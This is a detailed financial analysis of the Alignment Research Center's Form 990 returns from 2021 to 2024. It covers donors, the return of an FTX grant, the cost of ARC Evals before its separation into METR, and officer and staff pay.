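# The Alignment Research Center's Form 990 returns, 2021 to 2024: grants, spending and pay

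## What ARC's returns contain and how to read them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a US charity that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to act in line with human interests. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021, according to *Alignment Research Center*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. In its first year ARC was a very small theoretical research group that hired one research intern and published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on an open problem in aligning machine learning systems. In 2022 it began a second project, ARC Evals, to test what the most capable AI systems can do. By 2023 ARC Evals accounted for most of ARC's spending. In May 2024 it became a separate charity, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and the theory team remained at ARC.

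Much of what outsiders can learn about ARC's money comes from Form 990, the public return that most larger US tax-exempt organisations file each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). ARC's four known returns cover 2021 to 2024.

### Who files a Form 990, and when

Form 990 is an information return that lets the IRS and the public see what a tax-exempt organisation did, what it received and spent, and whom it paid. ARC owes no income tax on the donations that fund it. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) require an organisation to file the full form if it has gross receipts of at least $200,000 in the year or total assets of at least $500,000 at the end of it. Smaller organisations may choose a short version, Form 990-EZ, and those that normally take in $50,000 or less need only send an electronic notice. ARC had to file the full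 form in its first year because of its receipts alone, with $475,650 of revenue and $323,598 of assets.

ARC's accounts follow the calendar year, so each return is due by 15 May of the following year. ARC can get an automatic extension to mid-November by filing Form 8868, and it appears to have relied on extensions from the start. Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*, a profile in a commercial database of nonprofits, gives 4 August 2022 as the date on which the IRS received the first return. The next two arrived on 15 November 2023 and 15 November 2024. The IRS can currently fine an organisation with ARC's recent income $130 a day for a late, incomplete or incorrect return, up to a total of $65,000.

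Anyone can ask a charity for its returns. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications* says each return must stay available for three years from its due date or filing date, whichever is later. It is easier to search Nonprofit Explorer, ProPublica's free database of Form 990 returns, for ARC's employer identification number (EIN), 86-3605182. The database holds IRS data for filings processed in 2012 or later. ProPublica warns on its organisation pages, including the one for another charity, *Archbridge Institute*, that the database may not reflect amended returns.

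Since charities file electronically, each recent return exists as a file of tagged fields (XML), and several websites build their own summaries from these files. The tagged fields hold what ARC filed. The summaries go wrong in small ways:

- Siviq, which prints the raw fields below its own tables, omits a $62,187 line for research awards from its table of ARC's 2024 expenses, so the rows add up to less than the total.
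- Intellispect puts the growth of ARC's expenses up to 2022 at 204.9% a year over two years. ARC had existed for less than two years, and its 2022 spending was more than nine times that of 2021. The lower rate is what comes out when one spreads that single rise over two years.
- Kindora attributes a $4,553,935 award to a "Form 990-PF, fiscal year 2025". Form 990-PF is the return for private foundations, which ARC is not, and the amount is the total of grants paid in ARC's ordinary return for 2024.

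### The parts of the return

The first page of each return summarises revenue, expenses and the difference between them for the current year and the year before, so readers can check one return against the previous one. ARC's 2023 return shows the same revenue, expenses and surplus for 2022 as the 2022 return.

Later pages break these totals down, listing expenses both by kind (salaries, rent, legal fees and so on) and by function. In 2023 the split by function was $5,102,119 for programs (the charity's work itself), $1,135,450 for management and $34,566 for fundraising. ARC's revenue over the four years consists of $20,204,526 in contributions and $112 in investment income. The investment income is oddly low, since ARC ended 2023 with $6,169,974 on the line for savings and temporary cash investments but reported only $54 of investment income for that year. Presumably the accounts paid almost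 no interest.

Filers must also describe their three largest programs by cost. The charity writes these descriptions itself, and they tend to present its work favorably. In 2023, for example, ARC wrote that a framework it had proposed "gained substantial traction across industry and the policy community". The cost that the filer must enter beside each description is more useful. ARC's 2023 and 2024 returns give separate costs for theoretical research and evaluations, and outsiders could not otherwise tell how much ARC spent on each.

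The balance sheet shows what the organisation owned and owed at the start and end of the year. Net assets are assets minus liabilities. At the end of 2024, ARC had assets of $3,691,533 and liabilities of $391,735, which left net assets of $3,299,798. The assets included $490,179 that METR owed ARC, so they were not all cash.

A separate table lists pay for directors, officers, key employees and the five highest-paid other employees. It shows each person's reportable compensation, which is the pay reported on a US wage or contractor tax form for the calendar year. Separate columns show benefits and any pay from a related organisation, meaning one linked to the filer by control or common control. A second list names up to five independent contractors who received more than $100,000. Pay for everyone else is included only in the totals.

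Schedule B, an attachment to Form 990, lists large donors. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a charity of ARC's type must give the IRS these donors' names and addresses but need not make them public. In the public copies of ARC's 2021, 2023 and 2024 returns, every donor field, including the amount, is filled with the word "RESTRICTED". The returns therefore show how much ARC received in a year, but readers have to find the donors' names in funders' own records.

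Schedule O is a space for written notes, and every filer must complete it. ARC used it in 2023 to report that evaluations had become the majority of its expenses and would move to a separate legal entity in 2024. The same schedule breaks down $1,546,300 of fees that the main form groups as "other", including $1,092,067 for research contractors. According to Schedule O, operations staff and an outside accounting firm complete the return, the treasurer reviews it, and the full board receives it before filing.

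### When money counts, and what stays out

ARC's 2021, 2023 and 2024 returns use accrual accounting, which records income when the organisation becomes entitled to it and costs when it incurs them, regardless of when cash changes hands. Under the accounting standard that the IRS accepts for Form 990, a charity reports a grant payable over several years in the first year, at its present value (the total, discounted because some of the money arrives later). A three-year grant of $3 million could therefore make a charity's income look high in the first year and low in the next two, even if the donor pays in equal instalments.

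This does not seem to have distorted ARC's figures much. Grants that a donor has promised but not yet paid appear as an asset on their own line of the balance sheet, and ARC reported nothing on that line at the end of any of the four years. It had evidently received the contributions it counted as revenue by the end of each year. The delay between receiving money and spending it still affects the figures. For example, a gift that arrives in December for the next year's work raises the surplus in the year it arrives and lowers the next year's result.

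Donors sometimes restrict how or when a charity may spend a gift. The charity still counts the gift as revenue, but its balance sheet lists the unspent part separately, as net assets with donor restrictions. ARC held $17,457 of this restricted money at the end of 2022, $1,146,000 at the end of 2023 and none at the end of 2024. Its unrestricted net assets at the end of 2023, $5,988,612, are therefore a better guide to what it could spend as it chose than its total net assets of $7,134,612.

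Form 990 revenue excludes donated services and the free use of premises, equipment or materials. If a law firm works for a charity without charge, ordinary accounting rules can require the charity to record the value of the work as income, with a matching expense, but the IRS excludes these amounts from the form. Its instructions give the example of a hotel that lets a disaster relief charity use some of its rooms, which the charity must leave out of its revenue. If another organisation buys certificates for those rooms and donates them, the charity reports their market value.

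The excluded amounts are fairly large for ARC, whose audited accounts include $709,495 of donated services in 2023 and $455,279 in 2024. Schedule D, which reconciles the audited accounts with the form, gives these totals but not the donors or the kind of service. Unlike donated services, gifts of property count as revenue on the form, and ARC's 2023 revenue includes $484,474 of noncash contributions at fair market value.

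Leaving out donated services doesn't change the surplus, because it lowers income and expenses by the same amount, but it makes ARC look somewhat smaller than it does in the audited accounts. For 2024, audited expenses are $9,509,462, against $9,054,183 on the form, and the difference is entirely donated services. For 2023, the totals are $6,969,173 and $6,272,135. That difference is $12,457 less than the donated services, because ARC listed a refund of an earlier contribution as an expense on the form, while the audited accounts appear to have deducted it from revenue. The 2021 return reports no audit.

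### ARC's totals, 2021 to 2024

ARC reported the following totals in its four returns. The first covers ten months, from 1 March to 31 December 2021.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end | Employees during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from 1 March) | $475,650 | $153,352 | +$322,298 | $322,298 | 2 |
| 2022 | $4,466,022 | $1,425,170 | +$3,040,852 | $3,363,150 | 8 |
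| 2023 | $10,043,597 | $6,272,135 | +$3,771,462 | $7,134,612 | 28 |
| 2024 | $5,219,369 | $9,054,183 | -$3,834,814 | $3,299,798 | 38 |

The figures agree with one another. Each year's surplus or deficit, added to the previous year's net assets, equals the net assets at the end of that year to the dollar. The 2024 return also lists contributions for 2021, 2022 and 2023, and all three figures match the original filings, so ARC had not revised them.

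Revenue roughly doubled between 2022 and 2023 and then halved. Expenses rose every year, though about half of the 2024 total was a transfer to METR as it separated from ARC. Even after that year's deficit, ARC's net assets were close to their level at the end of 2022.

The employee column counts everyone who was on ARC's payroll at any point in the calendar year, including interns and people who had left by December. This is because the IRS asks for the number of employees reported on Form W-3, the employer's annual summary of wage statements. The 38 employees for 2024 therefore include any evaluations staff whom ARC paid before the May separation, and ARC probably had considerably fewer employees at the end of that year.

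The employee count excludes contractors, and ARC used many of them. In 2023, when it had 28 employees, it filed 122 of the forms that report payments to people such as contractors. In 2022, ARC wrote that it had hired six staff for evaluations and three summer interns, yet it reported only eight employees, so some of the nine were probably contractors. The 2024 schedule on foreign activities lists 82 "employees" outside the United States, but ARC described their services as technical contractor work and spent $356,622 on them in total, so they do not belong in its headcount.

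### The 2025 return

In early December 2026, ARC's 2024 return was still the latest one publicly available. With an extension, its 2025 return was due less than three weeks earlier, on Monday 16 November, because the 15th was a Sunday.

Returns take time to reach the public databases, so the absence of ARC's 2025 return does not show that ARC filed late. Cause IQ posted ARC's 2022 figures on 9 January 2024, about eight weeks after the IRS received them. Nonprofit Explorer already has 2025 returns for some other charities, including the Archbridge Institute. If ARC again filed at the November deadline and the delay is similar, its 2025 figures should appear in January 2027. Once ARC has filed, it must supply a copy on request.

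## Who funded ARC, and what happened to the FTX grant

Almost all of ARC's $20.2 million of income from 2021 to 2024 came from donations. ARC reported no income from government grants, membership dues or fundraising events in any of the four years, and no program service revenue, which is the fees a charity earns through its work. ARC Evals therefore evidently didn't charge OpenAI or Anthropic for testing their models in 2023, although the returns don't show whether either company donated.

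The public copies of Schedule B omit donors' names, so donors have to be identified from what funders disclose. Many funders publish lists of their grants, and foundations and charities must name the organisations they support on their own returns. Individuals who give directly do not have to publish anything, so the grants that outsiders can find are mostly from institutions.

### Grants that funders have disclosed

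Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, lists two grants to ARC for general support. It recommended $265,000 in March 2022 and $1,250,000 in November 2022, intending the second to cover two years. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, was on ARC's board at the time.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funded both grants. The November grant appears on Good Ventures' own site and under Good Ventures' name on Cause IQ, so it is easy to count twice. Granted AI, a database that draws on private foundations' returns, dates the two payments to 2022 and 2023.

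The largest known sum was a recommended $3,247,000 for ARC Evals, listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). The fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and other donors. It warned that some of the recommended grants might not happen. Austin (2023) reposted the list on 30 April 2023 in *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*.

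This $3,247,000 seems to have reached ARC through two charities. Cause IQ lists $1,846,000 for ARC Evals from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, published a $1,401,000 grant to the same team on 6 July 2023. The two amounts add up to exactly $3,247,000, so they are almost certainly the same money.

Cause IQ also lists $1,500,000 in general support from Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that hosted several effective altruism projects. The entry has no year, but Cause IQ added it in July 2024, so the payment probably dates from 2023 or earlier. In August 2023 the Longtermism Fund (2023), which makes grants on the advice of Longview Philanthropy, announced $220,000 for governance work by ARC's evaluations project. Effective Ventures had links to this fund, so the $220,000 could be part of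 the $1,500,000, though the stated purposes differ.

| Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $265,000 | March 2022 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Good Ventures | $1,250,000 | November 2022, over two years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Founders Pledge | $1,846,000 | Probably 2023 | ARC Evals | Cause IQ |
| Future of Life Institute | $1,401,000 | July 2023 | ARC Evals | Future of Life Institute |
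| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | $1,500,000 | Unknown | General support | Cause IQ |
| Longtermism Fund | $220,000 | August 2023 | ARC Evals | Longtermism Fund |
| **Total** | **$6,482,000** | | | |

These grants account for 32% of ARC's contributions over the four years. The other $13,722,526, or 68%, has no known donor. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $3,247,000 was separate from the two charities' grants, the share with no known donor would be 52%.

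About 47% of the 2023 contributions have a known source, if Founders Pledge and the other 2023 funders all paid that year. For 2022, only $265,000 of the $4,466,000 in contributions can be traced with certainty, although the Effective Ventures money may also belong to that year. None of the known grants dates from 2021 or 2024, and ARC received $5,219,333 in 2024. Cause IQ counts four grants beyond the three it names, and the $265,000 from Good Ventures is probably one of those four.

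### What the 75% public support figure means

ARC's 2024 return reports public support of 74.77%. The IRS uses this figure to distinguish public charities from private foundations, and it does not show how much of ARC's money came from small donors. A charity passes the main test if at least a third of its support is public. The calculation covers up to five years, which for ARC meant 2021 to 2024.

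Gifts from a private donor count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Gifts from other publicly supported charities count in full. For ARC, the sums were:

- Cap for each private donor: 2% of $20,204,638 = $404,093
- Public support: $20,204,526 in contributions − $5,098,523 above the cap = $15,106,003
- Public support as a share of the total: $15,106,003 ÷ $20,204,638 = 74.77%

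Good Ventures is a private foundation, so only $404,093 of the $1,515,000 it gave counted as public support. Founders Pledge is a charity, so its $1,846,000 could count in full even if all of it came from one wealthy person. A high public support figure can therefore come from a few very large donors.

The $5,098,523 also helps estimate how much the missing donors gave. Good Ventures accounts for $1,110,907 of it, which leaves $3,987,616 from other private donors who exceeded the cap. A single donor would have given about $4.4 million over the four years, and several donors would have given more than that in total. This assumes that ARC counted the gifts from Founders Pledge, the Future of Life Institute and Effective Ventures in full. If it capped those gifts too, the known grants would still leave more than $230,000 of the excluded amount unexplained.

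So ARC probably had at least one large private donor who is not in the table. That donor may well be an individual, because private foundations must list their grants and Granted AI shows only Good Ventures. The same calculation for 2023 leaves $2,842,908 from other private donors. The increase since then suggests they gave at least another $1.1 million in 2024.

The 2023 figures also support the view that Tallinn's money came through the two charities. The cap was then $299,705. A direct gift of $3,247,000 from Tallinn, together with the Good Ventures grants, would have put about $4.16 million above the cap, but ARC reported only $4,058,203. The 2021 return doesn't help settle this, because it gives the excluded amount as $9,513, exactly 2% of ARC's support that year. Whoever completed the form seems to have entered the cap instead of the amount above it.

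### The FTX grant

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt in November 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars. Earlier that year its charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, had given ARC $1.25 million, equal to 88% of what ARC spent in 2022.

In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced that it intended to return the full amount because the money "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors". Working out how to do this responsibly might take some time, depending on the bankruptcy proceedings, and ARC would set the money aside unspent until then. ARC said it might change its decision if the situation changed, for example if customers and creditors were unexpectedly made whole.

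ARC considered this an easy decision for itself, because it had not spent most of the money and had other supporters happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was more complex for organisations that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not otherwise have done.

ARC's accounts support its reasons. It had $4,707,016 in cash and savings at the end of 2022. Without the FTX money it would have had $3,457,016, more than twice its spending that year. Open Philanthropy's second grant was for the same amount as the FTX grant and came in the month FTX collapsed. It may have been meant as a replacement, though Open Philanthropy's description of the grant does not mention FTX.

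In 2024, the Alignment Research Center updated its statement to say it had returned the grant, "less legal and administrative expenses", to the FTX bankruptcy estate, which collects the failed company's assets to pay its creditors.

### The FTX money on ARC's balance sheet

ARC's year-end balance sheets show a debt that matches the grant:

| End of year | Cash and savings | Accounts payable | Other liabilities | Net assets |
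|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $323,598 | $1,300 | $0 | $322,298 |
| 2022 | $4,707,016 | $103,054 | $1,250,000 | $3,363,150 |
| 2023 | $7,201,835 | $277,151 | $0 | $7,134,612 |
| 2024 | $3,163,303 | $391,735 | $0 | $3,299,798 |

"Other liabilities" is the line for debts that don't fit elsewhere on the form. Filers are supposed to describe these debts in Schedule D, but Intellispect's summary of the 2022 return omits the description. The link to FTX is therefore an inference from the exact amount, the date and ARC's promise to set the money aside.

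The only obvious alternative is Open Philanthropy's $1,250,000 grant, which ARC could have recorded as a liability if it had received the money before earning it. But Good Ventures made its payment in 2023, and ARC left the form's separate line for deferred revenue at zero.

The 2022 figures also show that ARC did not count the FTX grant as revenue that year. Its reported surplus accounts for the whole rise in its net assets. Money that a charity holds but owes to someone else increases its assets and liabilities equally, so its net assets do not change. If ARC had left the grant in revenue and also recorded a debt of $1,250,000, it would have needed a matching expense.

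ARC recorded no expense for returning the FTX grant in 2022. It spent $1,425,170 that year, and its largest single expense was $671,392 for salaries. ARC must either have kept the grant out of revenue from the start or have reversed the entry before the end of the year. Including the grant would have raised its 2022 contributions from $4,466,000 to $5,716,000.

### When ARC returned the money

The liability was gone by 31 December 2023. The simplest explanation is that ARC paid the FTX estate during 2023 and posted its update later.

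The balance sheet alone cannot prove this. ARC's cash and savings rose by $2,494,819 in 2023, $1,276,643 less than its surplus. Repaying a $1,250,000 debt would explain nearly all of the difference, because repayment uses cash without counting as an expense. But ARC could instead have decided that it no longer owed the money and counted it as revenue, which would have produced the same difference by raising the surplus without bringing in any cash.

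The 2024 return makes the second explanation unlikely. If ARC had moved the money into revenue in 2023 and then paid the estate in 2024, the payment should appear among its 2024 expenses. Siviq's copy of the return has no line that fits. All $4,553,935 of grants went to METR, and the largest line apart from grants and salaries was $650,637 for miscellaneous fees. ARC could have subtracted the payment from its 2024 contributions instead, but it had not treated an earlier refund that way on the form.

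That $12,457 refund in 2023 was only 1% of the FTX grant, so it cannot be the payment to the estate. It may have been the unused part of a restricted gift, since ARC held $17,457 of restricted money at the end of 2022.

Two other recipients of money linked to FTX reached agreements with its lawyers in late 2023. ProPublica promised in December 2022 to return $1.6 million from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation, and announced an agreement with the FTX debtors on 22 November 2023 (ProPublica, 2022). Stanford University said in September 2023 that it would return all the gifts it had received from FTX, which a lawsuit put at about $5.5 million (Pollard and Randles, 2023, *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts*).

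No known court filing names ARC, and ARC has not published when it paid or how much it deducted. Its legal fees give a rough idea of the deduction. They rose from $30,778 in 2022 to $143,781 in 2023, then fell to $72,518 in 2024. If ARC deducted all its 2023 legal fees and nothing else, it returned about $1.11 million. Those fees probably covered other work too, which would make the deduction smaller, while administrative costs would make it larger.

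### What FTX's creditors recovered

FTX's customers and creditors did much better than most people expected in 2022. In October 2024 the bankruptcy court approved a plan to pay them up to $16.3 billion, according to CoinDesk (2024). ARC's $1.25 million was less than 0.01% of that amount.

Whether the plan made creditors whole, which was the condition in ARC's reservation, depends on how their losses are valued. The plan valued customers' holdings at November 2022 prices, and on that basis most creditors were due to get back everything they had lost, with interest. But by October 2024 bitcoin's price had roughly quadrupled, so customers who had held bitcoin at FTX would receive far less than their coins were then worth. The court approved the plan at least nine months after the $1,250,000 liability left ARC's balance sheet. If ARC paid in 2023, it did so before it could know how much creditors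 would recover.

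## What ARC Evals cost before it became METR

ARC Evals cost $4,163,939 in 2023, its first full year, and another $2,085,647 in the early months of 2024. ARC also gave METR $4,553,935 when the two organisations separated. The 2023 and 2024 returns divide ARC's spending as follows:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, running costs | $4,163,939 | $2,085,647 |
| Transfer to METR | $0 | $4,553,935 |
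| Theory | $938,180 | $1,880,951 |
| Management and fundraising | $1,170,016 | $533,650 |
| **Total** | **$6,272,135** | **$9,054,183** |

### 2022: the first hires and the prize contest

ARC described three programs in its 2022 return: theoretical research, the new evaluations project, and a prize contest followed by a one-week retreat for the winners. The six evaluations staff worked on machine learning research, software engineering and data generation. Intellispect's extracts from the return include these descriptions but not each program's cost, so the 2022 cost of evaluations is unknown.

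The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI model to give the true answer when it has the information to do so. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposed solutions and received 197 proposals. It announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The main prizes totaled $250,000 and averaged about $7,800. It is unclear whether the $274,000 includes the $70,000 that ARC had earlier awarded to eight people.

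ARC's return for the year shows $262,000 of grants. Individuals in the United States received $183,000, foreign recipients $74,000 and US organisations $5,000. The total is $12,000 less than ARC announced in prizes, and the reason for the difference is not in the published figures.

The rest of ARC's 2022 spending came to $1,163,170, a rough upper limit on what evaluations cost. The true figure was probably below $800,000, because $365,792 of that spending went to Mark Xu, a theory researcher.

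### 2023: most of ARC's spending

Evaluations accounted for 82% of ARC's program expenses in 2023 and 66% of its total spending. The second percentage is lower because total spending includes management and fundraising, which ARC did not divide between the two teams. If evaluations also accounted for 82% of those shared costs, the full cost of evaluations was about $5.1 million.

ARC reported that the team had developed an initial method for testing AI agents on realistic tasks. The team also ran exploratory tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. ARC didn't name the models or give a cost for each test, so readers can't tell from the return how much it cost to evaluate a single model.

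The third achievement ARC reported was a "preventative framework", probably the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company commits in advance to safeguards that depend on how dangerous its models become. METR's list of posts, *Updates*, includes an explanation of these policies dated 26 September 2023.

The theory team was much smaller. It hired two people, hosted five visiting researchers, ran some early experiments and held another prize round, for a mathematical problem about filling in missing entries of a matrix.

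ARC's return also lists some costs for the whole organisation without splitting them by team. ARC spent $1,092,067 on research contractors, $637,981 on information technology, $190,897 on recruitment and $80,000 on cyber security.

Most of the money for contractors, technology and recruitment must still have gone to evaluations. ARC counted $1,879,834 of those three costs as program expenses, twice the theory team's entire budget. Two theory researchers, Xu and Jacob Hilton, earned $523,503 between them. If ARC charged all their pay to theory, the team had at most $414,677 left for everything else. Evaluations would then have accounted for at least $1,465,157, or 78%, of the three costs.

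The changes from year to year also suggest that evaluations used most of the technology budget:

| Expense, whole organisation | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, benefits and payroll taxes | $715,739 | $3,479,531 | $3,060,609 |
| Contractors and other fees | $286,244 | $1,546,300 | $650,637 |
| Information technology | $21,709 | $637,981 | $110,760 |
| Premises | $9,463 | $228,622 | $395,119 |

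ARC's technology spending rose almost thirtyfold in the first full year of evaluations and fell by 83% in the year the evaluations team left. Premises costs kept rising, so the theory team may have stayed in the office, or ARC may have continued to pay for space that METR used.

In 2023 ARC paid 24 contractors outside the United States a total of $288,193, or about $12,000 each. In 2024 it paid 82, and the average payment fell to about $4,300. Some of the 2024 payments may have been bounties, which the team had offered in December 2023 for ideas, detailed specifications and working versions of test tasks that would be hard for AI agents.

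ARC reported $13,050 of lobbying in 2023, about 0.2% of its spending. One staff member advised on the drafting of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest AI models, and had "a few conversations with federal legislators". The return does not name the person or their team. ARC could have spent up to $463,607 on lobbying that year without owing tax on it, according to the limit calculated in Siviq's copy of the return. ARC reported no lobbying in 2024.

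### Three dates for the separation

ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC "in the coming months" and become a standalone organisation. On 4 December it announced its new name, METR, and said its incubation period at ARC was ending. According to ARC's 2024 return, the separation was completed in May 2024.

Between December and May, the team used the name METR but still belonged to ARC, so ARC's returns include its costs for those months, even for work published under the METR name. In February 2024, for example, METR published a review of 2023, which it called its "first full year of operation", although ARC had paid for that year's work.

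The staff probably moved to METR's payroll shortly before May. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's 2024 return, lists pay from a related organisation, presumably ARC, for several METR staff. For four of them, this was 30% to 33% of their pay for the year. If they earned the same amount each month, they moved in the second half of April.

### 2024: the transfer to METR

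ARC's 2024 return lists $6,639,582 in expenses for evaluations, of which $4,553,935 was the transfer to METR. The remaining $2,085,647 covers the team's work before the separation. That is $521,000 a month if ARC paid for four months, or $417,000 if it paid for five, compared with an average of $347,000 a month in 2023.

In those months the team published methods and resources for testing how well AI systems can act autonomously. ARC also credited it with expanding the engineering team that later released an open-source platform for such tests, and with helping companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop risk management policies.

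The transfer consisted of $4,477,169 in cash and $76,766 in other assets, almost certainly equipment. ARC began the year with equipment worth $96,644, recorded $19,744 of depreciation and ended the year with $134. Depreciation leaves exactly $76,766 of the decline unexplained, so METR seems to have received nearly all of ARC's equipment at book value.

Altogether, ARC gave METR an amount equal to 64% of ARC's net assets at the start of the year. ARC answered yes to the Form 990 question on whether it had disposed of more than 25% of its net assets. Some of the money may have come from donations, such as the Founders Pledge grant, that ARC could use only for evaluations. That would help explain why ARC's $1,146,000 of restricted money was gone by the end of the year.

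### ARC's 2024 result without the transfer

The transfer also explains why ARC reported a deficit of $3,834,814 in 2024. The IRS form treats a grant to another charity as an expense, in the same way as salaries or rent. Leaving it out gives a better idea of ARC's ordinary spending:

- Expenses: $9,054,183 − $4,553,935 = $4,500,248
- Result: $5,219,369 in revenue − $4,500,248 = a surplus of $719,121

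ARC's donations in 2024 more than covered the theory team, about four months of evaluations and the cost of running the organisation, so the reported deficit doesn't show that ARC was overspending.

The $719,121 could slightly overstate ARC's financial position. Some donors may have given ARC money in 2024 to pass on to METR. The calculation excludes the payment to METR but still counts any such donations as ARC's income. The public returns do not show how much of the year's revenue, if any, came from these donations.

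ARC was also smaller after the separation. Theory, management and fundraising cost $2,414,601 in 2024, including some management costs from the months before METR left. ARC's net assets at the end of the year would cover about 16 months of spending at that rate. But the theory team's costs doubled from 2023 to 2024, when it hired three full-time researchers and hosted about eight visitors.

### METR's own return

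METR reported $13,639,155 of revenue and $8,234,524 of expenses for 2024. The surplus of $5,404,631 equals its net assets at the end of the year, which suggests that METR counted the transfer from ARC as revenue. If METR had added the transfer directly to its net assets, they would have been higher than the surplus.

Adding the two charities' revenues together would count the $4,553,935 twice, first when donors gave it to ARC and again when ARC gave it to METR. Adding their expenses would also count it twice, because ARC recorded the transfer as an expense and METR recorded further expenses when it spent the money.

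| 2024 | ARC | METR | Simple total | Total without the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5,219,369 | $13,639,155 | $18,858,524 | $14,304,589 |
| Expenses | $9,054,183 | $8,234,524 | $17,288,707 | $12,734,772 |
| Surplus or deficit | -$3,834,814 | $5,404,631 | $1,569,817 | $1,569,817 |

The transfer made up a third of METR's revenue. Without it, METR would still have had a surplus of $850,696. Part of the remaining $9,085,220 in revenue may have come through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme whose support METR announced in October 2024.

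Based on the two returns, evaluations cost roughly $10.3 million over the whole of 2024, with $2,085,647 from ARC and $8,234,524 from METR. That is about twice the estimated full cost in 2023. METR's budget has probably grown a great deal since 2024, as it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

METR owed ARC $490,179 at the end of 2024. Siviq's copy of ARC's return lists this debt as an "intercompany receivable" but does not give the reason for it. ARC may have paid some of METR's bills while the new charity was setting up its own accounts. The debt is separate from the $4,553,935 grant, which METR did not have to repay. METR's return shows total liabilities of $1,139,575, enough to include the full debt.

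## What officers and staff were paid, and who governed ARC

ARC spent $7.4 million on salaries, benefits and payroll taxes from 2021 to 2024, about 60% of its expenses excluding the transfer to METR. According to its returns, none of this went to Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and led it for most of that time. ARC's highest-paid employee was a researcher in 2022 and 2023, and the president in 2024.

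### Whose pay the returns show

ARC must list its directors and officers even if it pays them nothing. It must also list key employees, who help run the organisation or manage a large part of it and receive more than $150,000. The five highest-paid other employees appear only if they receive more than $100,000. Both thresholds include pay from related organisations.

In 2023, 14 people received more than $100,000 from ARC, and the return names six of them. It lists only four of the six as highest-paid employees, so ARC seems to have left out a fifth. In 2024, six people received more than $100,000, and the return names them all.

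Reportable compensation includes salary and bonuses. It leaves out the employer's share of payroll taxes and most of what an employer pays for health insurance and pensions. Some of these benefits appear under "other compensation", which was between $2,000 and $8,000 a year for most of ARC's listed staff.

For 2023, ARC separately listed two contractors, one paid $127,733 for engineering and the other $112,520 for operations. It reported no contractor paid more than $100,000 in 2024.

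### Christiano's unpaid work

Christiano was president in 2021 and 2022, working an average of 60 hours a week. The 2023 return lists him as chair of the board at 40 hours a week, and the 2024 return lists him as a board member at a quarter of an hour a week. All four returns report his pay as $0 without giving a reason.

If ARC had paid its director a salary of $300,000, roughly what its top researcher earned in 2023, its spending would have been about a fifth higher in 2022 and more than twice as high in 2021. The donated services in ARC's audited accounts for 2023 may include some of Christiano's work.

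The fall in Christiano's hours fits his move in 2024 to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, where he was head of AI safety. Jacob Hilton, until then a researcher, became ARC's president. Christiano has since returned to ARC, which by September 2026 listed him as executive director and president, and Hilton as a full-time researcher. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, also introduced Christiano as ARC's head that November. Christiano is also on OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee, as he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026).

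### Paid officers and key employees

ARC paid no officers in 2021 or 2022. The returns for the next two years list three paid officers and key employees:

| Year | Person | Role | Pay from ARC | Pay from METR | Other compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Kyle Scott | Treasurer and secretary | $151,507 | $0 | $200 |
| 2023 | Elizabeth Barnes | Evaluations lead | $224,576 | $0 | $5,989 |
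| 2024 | Jacob Hilton | President | $328,284 | $0 | $12,981 |
| 2024 | Kyle Scott | Treasurer and secretary | $94,127 | $141,577 | $0 |

Barnes was a key employee rather than an officer. Scott had kept ARC's books since its first year, before he became an officer.

Scott earned $235,704 in 2024, of which ARC paid $94,127 and METR, a related organisation, paid $141,577. Siviq's table gives his total as only $94,127 and puts the $141,577 under "Other", as if it were benefits, but the raw data below the table lists it as pay from a related organisation. ProPublica's summary of METR's return confirms this, showing $141,577 from METR and $94,127 from a related organisation.

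ARC's expenses also match this reading. The $435,392 it reported for officers and key employees in 2024 equals Hilton's pay and other compensation plus Scott's $94,127.

Siviq's 2023 figure for "top officer pay" is also misleading. Siviq puts it at 3.0% of revenue, higher than at 79% of similar nonprofits. That percentage matches the pay of Hilton, who was not an officer that year. Scott was the only paid officer, and his pay was 1.5% of revenue.

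### Researchers and technical staff

The returns also name these employees, who were neither officers nor key employees in the years shown:

| Employee | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Xu, researcher | $365,792 | $224,851 | $197,284 |
| Jacob Hilton, researcher | Not listed | $298,652 | President |
| Luke Miles, technical staff | Not listed | $203,601 | Not listed |
| Hjalmar Wijk, technical staff | Not listed | $194,290 | Moved to METR |
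| Eric Neyman, researcher | Not listed | Not listed | $239,060 |
| David Matolcsi, researcher | Not listed | Not listed | $200,337 |
| Victor Lecomte, researcher | Not listed | Not listed | $137,366 |
| Lucas Sato, technical staff | Not listed | Not listed | $122,301 |

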